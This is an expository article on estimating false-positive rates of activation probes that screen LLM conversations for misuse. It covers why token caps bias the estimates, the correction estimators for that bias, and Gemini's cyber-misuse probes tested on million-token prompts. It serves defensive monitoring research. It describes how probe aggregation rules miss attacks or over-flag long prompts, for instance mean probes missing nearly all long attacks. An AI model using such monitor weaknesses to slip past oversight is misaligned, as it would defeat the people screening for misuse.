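# False-positive rates measured on subsampled negatives: why token caps understate them and how to estimate them without bias

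## False positives, and the unit over which they are counted

A false positive is an alarm on a case that lacks what the detector is meant to find, as when a spam filter marks a genuine email from a bank as spam or a scan shows a tumour in a healthy lung. Statisticians call the harmless cases negatives, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that set off an alarm. The rate depends on the detector, on what the testers count as one case, and on how much of each case they run through the detector.

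Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face both problems. They screen conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and nearly everything they screen is harmless. A single conversation can be as long as several novels, so testing a detector on all the harmless text is expensive, and testers are tempted to score only some of it. If they do, they measure the false-positive rate on that portion, although they want the rate for all the harmless text.

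### One harmless rollout, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a long security bulletin into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The bulletin and summary together make up one rollout, which is a complete run of a model on one input, including all the input and output text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this rollout has 8,192 of them. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long vector of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer.

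A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In the simplest kind, the score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$$

where $x_j$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of weights learned from labelled examples, and $b$ is a constant. A high score means that the activation resembles those of harmful text in the training data. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving at six orders of magnitude compared with using a second language model as the monitor.

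The detector has to turn 8,192 token scores into one decision. An aggregation rule first combines them into a single score for the rollout. McKenzie et al. tried the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two kinds of weighted average, and the highest value of a rolling average. The detector raises an alarm if the rollout's score exceeds a fixed threshold.

The choice of rule alone can determine whether a detector alarms. If 8,191 tokens of the bulletin score −4 and one, the word "payload", scores +3, the mean is −3.999 and the maximum is +3. With the threshold at 0, a detector that takes the maximum alarms on the bulletin, and one that takes the mean does not.

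Such spikes occur in practice. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes harmless exchanges that most of the tested probes flagged because they gave too much weight to specialist vocabulary and too little to the exchange's plainly benign purpose. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's misuse detectors, that a single token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole exchange. They therefore smooth the scores, and during training they do this by averaging over 16 neighbouring tokens. A 16-token average would also smooth out the spike in the bulletin, since any window containing "payload" averages about −3.6.

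A mean over all tokens can miss a harmful request that takes up only a few lines in a large body of innocent code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) bases some of its probes on a maximum for this reason. Designers concerned about long inputs repeatedly choose some form of maximum, and under a plain maximum a single token above the threshold is enough to trigger an alarm. The any-alarm rate is the share of negative rollouts in which at least one token crosses the threshold. For a detector that takes the plain maximum, this is the false-positive rate per rollout.

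### Four counts

Now put a million rollouts through a detector, 100 of them harmful. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rollouts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless rollouts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The true-positive rate, also known as recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful rollouts that set off the alarm: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless rollouts that do: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It is 80 of 10,079, or 0.8%, so a reviewer would open about 126 alarms for each harmful rollout found.

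Changing the threshold moves the true-positive and false-positive rates together, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before it decides. Averaged over nine test sets, its accuracy was 80.6%, and it caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When they tightened the threshold until the false-positive rate was 1%, the true-positive rate fell to 13.8%. In a forum post titled *PSA*, a researcher with a background in data privacy urged people who build detectors for misbehaving AI to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, so that readers can compare detectors at the same rates.

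### Rare harm needs a very low rate

The 0.8% precision is correct, even though the detector catches four in five harmful rollouts and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless ones. The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated within one row of the table, but precision combines both rows, and the harmless row contains 9,999 times as many rollouts.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms on the same traffic to about 500 and raises precision to 80 in 580, or 13.8%. Catching more of the harmful rollouts would help far less. If the detector caught all 100, precision would be 1.0% at the 1% false-positive rate and 16.7% at the 0.05% rate. Working systems can achieve the lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flagged 0.05% of queries, a share that includes both correct and false alarms.

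Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions of ten records each. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. He also thought that someone monitoring the alarms would probably stop taking them seriously if half were false. He based this on studies of control rooms in power stations and mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

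A balanced test set can hide how low precision becomes when positives are rare. McKenzie and colleagues tested on equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, and their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones at a 1% false-positive rate. On such a set, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If high-stakes conversations were 1 in 10,000, the same two rates would give a precision of 0.4%. The researchers concluded that the probe could not work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but could serve as a low-compute first filter whose alarms go to a better classifier.

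A small absolute error in the false-positive rate can therefore have large effects. If a test estimates the rate at 0.05% but the true rate is 0.1%, precision is 7.4% instead of 13.8%, and the review team gets twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

### Tokens or rollouts

The counts so far have been of rollouts. A false-positive rate is defined only for a specified unit, meaning whatever is counted once, which can be a token, a rollout, a conversation, or a task that may take several rollouts.

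Suppose a detector scores each rollout by its highest token score, so one alarming token is enough to flag it. If 500 of 10,000 harmless rollouts contain one such token, and each rollout is 8,192 tokens long, the same 500 false positives give a rate of 5% per rollout (500 in 10,000) and about six in a million per token (500 in 81,920,000).

The per-token rate can't be converted into the per-rollout rate without knowing how the alarms are distributed across rollouts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states that if a share $p$ of tokens alarm and each rollout has $n$ tokens, the share of rollouts with any alarm lies between $p$ and $np$. The example is at the top of that range because each of its 500 alarming tokens is in a different rollout. At the same token rate of six in a million, the per-rollout rate would be 0.1% if those tokens fell in ten rollouts, fifty in each, and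 0.01% if they all fell in one.

The same effect appears outside error rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. A reader who saw only one of these figures could overestimate or underestimate how common the signs are by a factor of seven.

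Researchers have proposed different units for counting false positives. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors for scoring every system by network session. In his view, the proper unit is the data the detector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. Errors should therefore be counted per packet for a program that checks each packet by itself, and per session for one that follows a whole session. Gao instead treats the task as the unit, however many decisions the monitor makes along the way, because the operator bears the burden of false alarms per task, in staff time or interrupted work.

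For a probe that takes a maximum, the two views imply different units. McHugh's points towards tokens, because the comparison with the threshold can happen at every token. Gao's points towards conversations, because that is what a user loses when the detector wrongly cuts one off. McHugh's unit is useful for studying how the detector works. Gao's is better for deciding whether the detector is practical to run, and the per-token rate is close to useless for that decision because it looks tiny however many conversations are cut off.

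### Setting the threshold

Calibration means choosing the threshold on held-out data, which was not used in training, so that the false-positive rate meets a target. Anyone who does this also chooses a unit for counting false positives, whether or not they realize it.

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector for hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a robot's control model. For one of the detector's two scores, the researchers record the highest value in each harmless rollout and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those maxima plus a safety margin. On the calibration data, that score alone would therefore raise a false alarm in at most about 1% of rollouts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which aims to catch attackers who smuggle a model's weights out through its answers, sets a 1% false-positive rate per token instead. The researchers generate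 up to 500 tokens for each of 500 harmless prompts, pool the roughly 250,000 token scores, and flag the most suspicious 1%. At that rate, an honest 500-token answer would contain five flagged tokens on average. That may be harmless if the final verdict pools evidence over many tokens. But if one flagged token were enough to reject an answer, and flags were independent, more than 99% of honest 500-token answers would fail.

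Some teams choose a threshold without setting a target false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimise a weighted sum of errors in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

Calibration also needs enough negatives. If the true false-positive rate at some threshold is 5%, the chance that $m$ independent negatives produce no false positives is $0.95^m$, which first drops below 5% at $m = 59$. Gao therefore gives 59 as the smallest number of harmless units that can support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 0.05% takes 5,990. The units must be independent. The 8,192 tokens of one security bulletin share an author, a topic and a vocabulary, so they provide far less evidence about how the detector handles other people's text than 8,192 independent units would.

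### Scoring less than everything

Any rate measured by a test is an estimate, and it can be biased. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate from repeating the same procedure many times. If a procedure gives 3% on average when the true rate is 5%, repeating it on more data of the same kind only makes people more confident in the 3%.

Variance measures how much the estimate scatters across repetitions, and it shrinks with more data. With a true rate of 5%, the typical scatter is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 independent rollouts and about 0.2 for 10,000.

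Go back to the 10,000 harmless rollouts with their 81.92 million tokens, and suppose that the testers can afford to score one token in eight. They could do it in any of these ways:

- keep the first 1,024 tokens of every rollout;
- keep 1,024 tokens of every rollout, chosen at random;
- choose 1,250 rollouts at random and keep all of their tokens.

Keeping the first tokens and keeping random tokens both impose a token cap, a limit on how many tokens of each rollout the testers score. Keeping whole rollouts preserves full coverage, so every token of every rollout in the test gets a score. Each method requires 10.24 million token scores. Which of them changes the measured false-positive rate, and in which direction?

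## A worked case: one set of harmless rollouts under three kinds of subsampling

For a detector that takes the maximum token score, both token caps lower the measured false-positive rate, while a random sample of whole rollouts gives the correct rate on average. How much a cap lowers the rate depends on how the tokens that score above the threshold are distributed within each rollout.

The errors are easier to see with a smaller token budget, so suppose the testers can now score only one token in sixteen, or 512 tokens per rollout. Suppose also that each of the 500 alarming rollouts contains a run of 16 consecutive tokens above the threshold, about a dozen words of security jargon, instead of a single spike. The other 9,500 rollouts have no tokens above the threshold, so the true false-positive rate is still 5% per rollout.

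### Why a cap can't add an alarm

Let $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{in}$ be the token scores of rollout $i$, and let $t$ be the threshold. Write $A_i = 1$ if the detector alarms on the full rollout, which happens when $\max_j s_{ij} > t$, and $A_i = 0$ if it doesn't. Now suppose that the testers keep only a subset $S_i$ of the tokens, and write $A_i^S$ for the alarm on that subset. Every score in the subset is also in the full set, so

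$$\max_{j \in S_i} s_{ij} \le \max_{j} s_{ij}.$$

If the maximum over the subset exceeds $t$, then so does the maximum over the whole rollout. Therefore $A_i^S \le A_i$ for every rollout, and averaging over all $N$ rollouts gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^S \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i.$$

The left side is the measured false-positive rate, and the right side is the true rate for those $N$ rollouts. The inequality holds for every choice of tokens, even one made by somebody who has already looked at the scores.

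The two sides of the inequality differ by the share of rollouts that lose all their alarming tokens. A rollout with 16 alarming tokens can lose 15 and still count as a false positive. The inequality also holds for harmful rollouts, so a cap understates the detection rate at a given threshold too.

The proof assumes that the threshold stays fixed and that a token's score stays the same whichever other tokens the testers drop.

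### Three ways to spend 5.12 million token scores

Suppose the testers keep the first 512 tokens of every rollout, and the runs are equally likely to start anywhere. A 16-token run can start at 8,177 positions in an 8,192-token rollout, and 512 of those positions put at least part of it in the first 512 tokens. So about 31 of the 500 alarming rollouts (6.3%) still raise an alarm under the cap, and the measured rate is 0.31%. This figure depends on the runs being spread evenly. If every run started in the first 512 tokens, the measured rate would be the correct 5%, and if every run started later, it would be zero.

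With 512 random tokens from each rollout, every token has a $q = 1/16$ chance of surviving. A rollout with $K$ alarming tokens keeps at least one of them with probability very close to

$$1 - (1-q)^K.$$

For $K = 16$ this is 64.4%, so the testers find about 322 of the 500 rollouts and report 3.2%. The reported rate now depends on the run's length but not its position. If each of the 500 rollouts had a single alarming token, the testers would report 0.31% from random sampling, no better than from the first 512 tokens. They would report 1.1% for runs of 4 and 4.9% for runs of 64.

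The same budget also covers 625 complete rollouts. If the testers draw them at random, about 31 of them, or 5%, contain a run.

| Tokens scored | Rollouts in the test | False positives found, on average | Measured rate, on average | Typical scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 of each rollout | 10,000 | 31 | 0.31% | 0.05 points |
| Random 512 of each rollout | 10,000 | 322 | 3.2% | 0.11 points |
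| All 8,192 of each rollout | 625 | 31 | 5% | 0.84 points |

The first-token cap and the whole-rollout sample yield the same number of false positives. With the cap, the testers divide that number by 10,000 rollouts, although they have read only a sixteenth of each one.

The caps also look more precise. Repeating the random-token test would give something like 3.1%, 3.3% and 3.2%, whereas the whole-rollout estimates would vary between roughly 4% and 6%. But the whole-rollout estimates would center on the right value for any aggregation rule, because the detector makes its normal decision on each sampled rollout.

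Sampling whole rollouts works poorly when false positives are very rare. At a true rate of 0.05%, only 5 of the 10,000 rollouts would trigger a false alarm, and about 72% of samples of 625 rollouts would include none of those five, giving an estimate of zero.

### Calibrating on capped rollouts

So far the threshold has been fixed. The cap causes a bigger problem if the testers also choose the threshold on capped rollouts, because the detector then raises more false alarms in use than they planned for.

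For a 1% false-positive rate, they would take the highest kept score from each harmless rollout and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The cap can lower a rollout's highest score but can't raise it, so this percentile is at most what it would be with every score kept. The threshold is therefore too low or, at best, correct.

Suppose that they calibrate on 512 tokens of each rollout, and that the detector in use reads all 8,192. A full rollout consists of 16 blocks of 512 tokens. If each block has a 1% chance of an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is

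$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 14.9\%.$$

In the earlier example with 999,900 harmless rollouts, that means about 149,000 false alarms instead of 9,999. If the detector still caught 80 harmful rollouts, its precision would fall from 0.8% to about 0.05%.

Blocks of one conversation are unlikely to be independent. If they are only identically distributed, with a 1% alarm rate in each position, Gao's bounds for tokens also apply to blocks. The full rate can then be anywhere from 1%, if the same rollouts trigger alarms in all 16 blocks, to 16%, if no rollout triggers an alarm in more than one.

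With random tokens, these limits hold however the text is arranged. If a rollout's 8,192 tokens are shuffled and split into 16 groups of 512, each group is a random sample of the kind used in calibration. Each therefore triggers an alarm at a rate of 1%, and the full rate can't exceed the sum, 16%. A first-token cap gives no such limit, because a conversation may open with a greeting that never triggers an alarm and continue with pages of code that nearly always do. The full rate could then be anything from 1% to 100%.

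A second test on rollouts with the same cap will give about 1% again, so it won't reveal the mistake. The extra alarms will appear only when the detector runs on full conversations. Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of length directly by running Gemini's misuse probes on both short and million-token prompts.

### Rates and scores that a cap can push upwards

Token caps don't always make false-positive rates look too low. The proof covers the any-alarm rate, and it no longer applies if the unit changes.

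The 500 runs contain 8,000 alarming tokens out of 81.92 million, a per-token rate of about 98 per million. Random sampling keeps on average 500 alarming tokens out of 5.12 million, which is the same rate. The per-token estimate is unbiased, even though the per-rollout estimate from the same tokens is 3.2% instead of 5%. A first-token cap can bias the per-token estimate in either direction. If every run lies within the first 512 tokens, the testers find all 8,000 alarming tokens among 5.12 million and report 1,563 per million, sixteen times the true rate. If every run comes later, they report zero.

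The direction of the error also depends on the detector using the maximum token score. Suppose a detector instead flags a rollout when its average token score exceeds 0.1, and that scores on harmless text are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of 512 scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, so it exceeds 0.1 in about 1.2% of rollouts. The average of 8,192 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.011, which puts the threshold nine standard deviations above the mean. A 512-token cap would therefore overstate this detector's false-positive rate, giving 1.2% when the detector would practically never flag a full harmless rollout.

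Capping can also lower the measured false-positive rate. If the scores averaged 0.2 instead of 0, practically every full rollout would trigger an alarm, but about 1.2% of the capped ones would not.

Averaging over a fixed number of opening tokens has caused errors in both directions in tests of memorization. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* describes tests of whether a fine-tuned model had memorized secret strings planted by the researchers. A common measure averages how improbable each token is under the model, here over the first 20 tokens. In one case, the model's memory was damaged only for parts of the secret beyond those 20 tokens, so the average stayed flat while exact recall dropped. In another, the average moved although the secret and the model's recall of it were unchanged, because almost all the movement was in the text before the secret. These are case studies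 of one model, and the effect sizes may not carry over, but they show why nobody can tell the direction of the error in a truncated average without looking at where the scores changed.

Whether the proof applies to a "max" detector also depends on what the maximum is taken over. McKenzie and colleagues define their maximum probe as the largest of the token scores, so the proof applies. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also tests a maximum, but takes it over the activation vectors before the linear probe computes a score. If that means the largest value in each coordinate, dropping a token can raise the score. Suppose two tokens have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the probe's weights are $(1, -1)$. The coordinate-wise maximum of both tokens is $(1, 1)$, which scores 0. If a cap removes the token $(0, 1)$, the maximum becomes $(1, 0)$, which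 scores 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the cap creates a false alarm.

The proof also doesn't cover the same paper's attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its weights always sum to one, so when a cap removes a token with a low score, that token's weight passes to the others and the total can rise.

Whether the proof holds for smoothed scores depends on when the smoothing happens. With the rolling-average rule that McKenzie and colleagues tried, it holds if the testers compute the averages on the full rollout and then discard some of them, because they are taking a maximum over a subset of fixed numbers. It can fail if they discard tokens first and then average the remaining ones as if they were adjacent. For example, if the scores are +3, −4, +3, −4, the window is two tokens and the threshold is 0, every window averages −0.5 and there is no alarm. If the testers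 discard the two −4s before smoothing, the one remaining window averages +3 and raises an alarm.

The running average in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* gives 10% of the weight to the current token and 90% to the previous smoothed value. If the previous smoothed value is −4 and the next token scores +3, the new value is −3.3. But if a cap removes everything before that token and the average restarts there, the smoothed value is +3. A cap that keeps the first tokens avoids this problem because each smoothed value depends only on the current token and earlier ones, which the cap also keeps.

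Subsampling can also change the scores themselves. In the language models behind chatbots, a token's activation depends on that token and the text before it, so cutting off the end of a conversation doesn't change the earlier activations. With random sampling, the testers have to run the model on the full text and discard scores afterwards, because a text made of every sixteenth word or so would produce quite different activations.

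Some other text classifiers read in both directions. The word "payload" might score high in an excerpt but low in the full document, where a later paragraph explains that the payload is a satellite's camera. Truncating the document can then cause an alarm that the full text would not, and the inequality no longer holds.

### Correcting for the dropped tokens

If the testers know that every alarming rollout has exactly 16 alarming tokens, they can easily correct for the alarms that a random-token cap misses. They divide the measured 3.2% by 0.644, the share of alarms the cap catches, and get 5%. Usually, though, they don't know how many alarming tokens each rollout has.

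One correction works for any number of alarming tokens. Suppose each token survives independently with probability $q$, and the testers count a rollout as $c_k$ when $k$ of its alarming tokens survive. They want the average count to be 1 for every rollout with at least one alarming token and 0 for every other rollout. A rollout with no alarming tokens always has $k = 0$, so $c_0$ must be 0.

If a rollout has one alarming token, the subsample includes that token with probability $q$. The rollout's average count is therefore $q c_1$, and setting this to 1 gives $c_1 = 1/q = 16$. This is ordinary inverse-probability weighting, in which an item with a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing counts as 16 when it appears.

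With two alarming tokens, the chance that exactly one survives is $2q(1-q)$, or about 11.7%. Counting each of those cases as 16 gives an average of 1.875, which is 0.875 too high. The excess can be offset only in cases where both tokens survive, which have a probability of 1 in 256, so each must count as $-0.875 \times 256 = -224$.

Continuing in this way fixes every later value. The general formula is

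$$c_k = 1 - \left(-\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k.$$

To check it, write $r = -(1-q)/q$. Each alarming token contributes a factor $r$ if it survives and 1 if it doesn't, so the average of $r^k$ over a rollout with $K$ alarming tokens is

$$(1 - q + qr)^K = 0^K.$$

This is 0 for any $K \ge 1$, so $c_k$ averages 1, and it is 1 for $K = 0$, so $c_k$ averages 0. The correction is therefore unbiased however many alarming tokens the rollouts contain.

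It is also useless for runs at $q = 1/16$. A rollout with one, two, three, four or five surviving alarms is counted as 16, −224, 3,376, −50,624 or 759,376 false positives, respectively. In a typical sample from the 500 alarming rollouts, 178 have no surviving alarms, 190 have one, 95 have two, 30 have three, 6 have four and 1 has five. The corrected counts add up to an estimated 538,672 false positives among 10,000 rollouts. If the rollout with five surviving alarms had none, the estimate would be −220,704.

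Klusowski and Wu (2018), in *Estimating the Number of Connected Components in a Graph via Subgraph Sampling*, analyse this formula in the language of networks and credit it to earlier work by Frank and Goodman. In their version, the alarming tokens are points, and lines join all the points that belong to the same rollout. Counting alarming rollouts then means counting the separate clusters when only some of the points are visible. The variance contributed by a cluster of $K$ points is

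$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^K.$$

At $q = 1/16$ this is 15 for a single token and $15^{16}$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$, for a run of 16. For the 500 runs, the typical error in the estimated false-positive rate is 573 million percentage points. For 500 single tokens it is 0.87 points, almost the same as for 625 whole rollouts.

The correction becomes stable once the testers keep at least half the tokens. At $q = 1/2$, it counts a rollout as 2 if an odd number of alarms remain in the sample and as 0 if an even number do, which is strange but harmless. Its typical error at this setting is 0.22 points. Scoring 5,000 complete rollouts takes the same compute, has the same typical error and needs no correction. When $q$ is below one half, the corrected estimate is less accurate than scoring complete rollouts with the same compute if each alarming rollout contains two or more alarming tokens.

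### Counting classes from a sample

Statisticians encountered this problem long before anyone monitored chatbots. Ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught, and scholars of ancient coins estimate how many dies a mint used from the coins found so far. In each case, the sample contains several members of some classes and none of others. In the capped test, the members are tokens that trigger an alarm, and the classes are the rollouts they came from.

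In *Sample complexity of the distinct elements problem*, Wu and Yang (2016) call the count of classes in a sample "what you see is what you get". They point out that this count is typically too low because it leaves out every class with no member in the sample. The 3.2% from random tokens comes from this kind of count.

Goodman (1949), in *On the Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, studied samples of a fixed size drawn without replacement. He proved that exactly one unbiased estimate exists if the sample is at least as large as the largest class, and that none exists without a limit on the size of the classes. He warned that the estimate "can be very unreasonable" and proposed modifications. Because the unbiased estimate is unique, there is no better-behaved unbiased formula for the same data. To get a stable answer, the testers must accept some bias, make an assumption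 about the runs, or collect different data.

Database engineers tried Goodman's estimate because they often need to know how many different values a column contains without reading the whole column. Haas, Naughton and colleagues (1995), in *Sampling-Based Estimation of the Number of Distinct Values of an Attribute*, tested estimators on about fifty columns from the records of an insurer, a telephone company and a university. Goodman's estimate had errors above 20,000% in some cases, even after they forced it to lie between the number of different values in the sample and the number of rows in the table. They dropped it and compared several biased estimators. None was best for every column, because the results depended on how unevenly the values were distributed.

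Some of these biased methods give sensible answers on the example. Let $f_k$ be the number of rollouts in which exactly $k$ alarms survive, and $d$ the number in which at least one does. Chao's estimator, $d + f_1^2/(2f_2)$, uses the numbers of rollouts with one and two surviving alarms to infer how many were missed, though Haas and colleagues note that it estimates only a lower bound. GEE multiplies $f_1$ by the square root of the inverse sampling fraction, which is 4 here, and adds the number of rollouts with two or more surviving alarms. Klusowski and Wu propose a smoothed version of the unbiased formula, which shrinks the very large weights on rollouts with many surviving alarms.

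The table applies each method to the average counts in the example at $q = 1/16$. The true rate is 5% in every column. The smoothed formula's setting for the total number of alarming tokens is 8,000 throughout.

| Method | Every alarming rollout has 16 alarming tokens | Every one has a single alarming token | Half have 16, half have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.2% | 0.31% | 1.8% |
| Chao | 5.1% | undefined, since $f_2 = 0$ | 3.1% |
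| GEE | 8.9% | 1.25% | 5.1% |
| Smoothed formula | 5.6% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| 625 whole rollouts | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Chao's estimator does very well when all the runs have the same length, but it misses two fifths of the false positives when half the runs are single tokens. GEE is nearly right in the mixed case, but only because its errors for long runs and single tokens happen to cancel. The estimates range from well under half the true rate to nearly double it. Someone who knew what the runs looked like could pick a suitable method, but the choice would be hard to justify from the capped scores alone.

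Theory limits how much a cleverer estimator could help. Suciu, in *Topics in Probabilistic and Statistical Databases*, gives a theorem by Charikar and others from 2000. For any estimator that reads $r$ of a table's $n$ rows, some table exists for which, with probability at least $\gamma$, the estimate is wrong by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-r}{2r}\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}.$$

With one row in sixteen sampled and $\gamma = 1/2$, that factor is about 2.3. The result applies to the worst-case table, and Wu and Yang explain that the hard case is distinguishing a population with a single class from one with almost a single class. Alarms spread over hundreds of rollouts don't resemble that case, so the factor of 2.3 limits what an estimator can guarantee but doesn't predict its error on the 10,000 rollouts.

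The required sample is smaller when the error is measured as a share of the population, but it is still large. Wu and Yang show that for a population of $k$ items, the sample needed to get within a small fixed share of $k$ grows in proportion to $k/\log k$, which is only slightly slower than $k$. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives the same growth rate when each item is kept independently with a fixed probability, as the tokens are here.

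*Sample complexity of population recovery* (Polyanskiy, Suresh and Wu, 2017) studies a problem even closer to the capped test. In a poll, each person answers a list of yes-or-no questions but skips each one with some probability, and the goal is to estimate what share of people would have answered no to everything. If people are rollouts, questions are tokens and a yes is an alarm, that share is one minus the false-positive rate. As long as people skip at most half the questions, the error shrinks with the number of people at the usual rate. When they skip a larger share $\epsilon$, a sample of $n$ people is only about as informative as $n^{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ people in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $\epsilon = 15/16$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about two people. The worst case needs lists of questions far longer than 8,192, so the capped test isn't as poor as a test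 on two rollouts. However, the unbiased correction becomes unstable at the same threshold of one half.

More recent methods haven't removed the difficulty. *From Single to Multiple Attributes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared classical estimators with neural networks trained to estimate the number of distinct values from a sample. Almost all the methods did well on single columns. On combinations of several columns, where there can be far more classes, even the trained networks made large errors if they had only the sample. For census data with one row in a thousand sampled, the errors were between 2 and 400 times those for single columns. One method, which uses exact figures for the individual columns, narrowed the range of possible answers somewhat.

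For a capped test, it also helps to know how many alarming tokens the harmless rollouts tend to contain. The testers can learn this by reading some rollouts in full.

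## Gemini's misuse probes on short and million-token prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of their misuse probes on harmless prompts, including very long ones read in full. The test used tens of thousands of short prompts and 812 long ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.12% of the short prompts and 82.14% of the long ones. The team had chosen the probe's threshold on short prompts, and further tests on short prompts would not have revealed the high false-positive rate on long ones.

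### The prompts and the thresholds

The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. They score what the user sends but not the model's answer. The researchers trained nearly all the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long.

The main test set of short prompts contains 33,132 harmless coding prompts. A smaller set contains harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A third set contains harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

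The researchers built the long prompts from coding queries in the main short test set. They had Gemini recall public code repositories related to each query, then added that code before or after the query until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about 1.04 million tokens. The long prompts therefore contain real users' requests, but no user sent them in this form.

For each probe, the team chose the threshold on 8,283 short harmless prompts and 483 short attacks, using the weighted sum of errors described earlier. The harmless prompts in this validation set contained no coding queries, so the test differed from it in subject as well as length. The team also trained each design from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the one that did best on the same validation data, so they used no long prompts to choose either the threshold or the seed.

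### Five ways to combine the tokens

The simplest probe in the study averages the token scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

A second probe uses the same kind of linear score but takes the maximum of an exponential moving average, in which each new token counts for half:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot x_j + \tfrac{1}{2} E_{j-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_j E_j.$$

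The other three first pass each activation $x_j$ through a small neural network, which turns it into a new vector $y_j$. The attention probe then computes several weighted averages and adds them up. Each average belongs to a head, which has one learned vector $v_h$ for scoring tokens and another, $q_h$, for weighting them:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}.$$

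The rolling-means probe computes the same kind of weighted average, but only within windows of ten consecutive tokens, and takes the highest window. For one head, this is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

MultiMax drops the weights altogether. Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds those scores:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j} \; v_h \cdot y_j.$$

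The subset argument from the worked case applies to each MultiMax head, and therefore to their sum. As with the smoothed scores in that case, it also applies to the moving-average and rolling-means probes if the cap keeps the first tokens, or if the testers smooth the scores before dropping any tokens. It doesn't apply to the mean probe or the attention probe.

Unlike a plain maximum, MultiMax can trigger an alarm on a long prompt even if no part of the prompt would do so alone. Suppose it has two heads and a threshold of 3. One token scores 2 on the first head and −1 on the second, and another scores −1 and 2. Either token alone gives a total of 1, but a prompt with both gives 2 + 2 = 4 and triggers an alarm. The 16% ceiling in the shuffled-blocks example therefore doesn't hold for MultiMax, because it adds up the alarm rates of the parts.

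The argument does not apply to some probes that use maxima. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The final design passes both the highest and the lowest values in the prompt to a last layer whose weights can be negative. If a maximum has a negative weight, dropping the token that produced it raises the probe's score.

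### Error rates on short and long prompts

The table gives results for the main short sets and the long sets. "MultiMax on attention" is a probe trained with attention weights and scored with the MultiMax rule.

| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
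| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Rolling means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax on attention | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |

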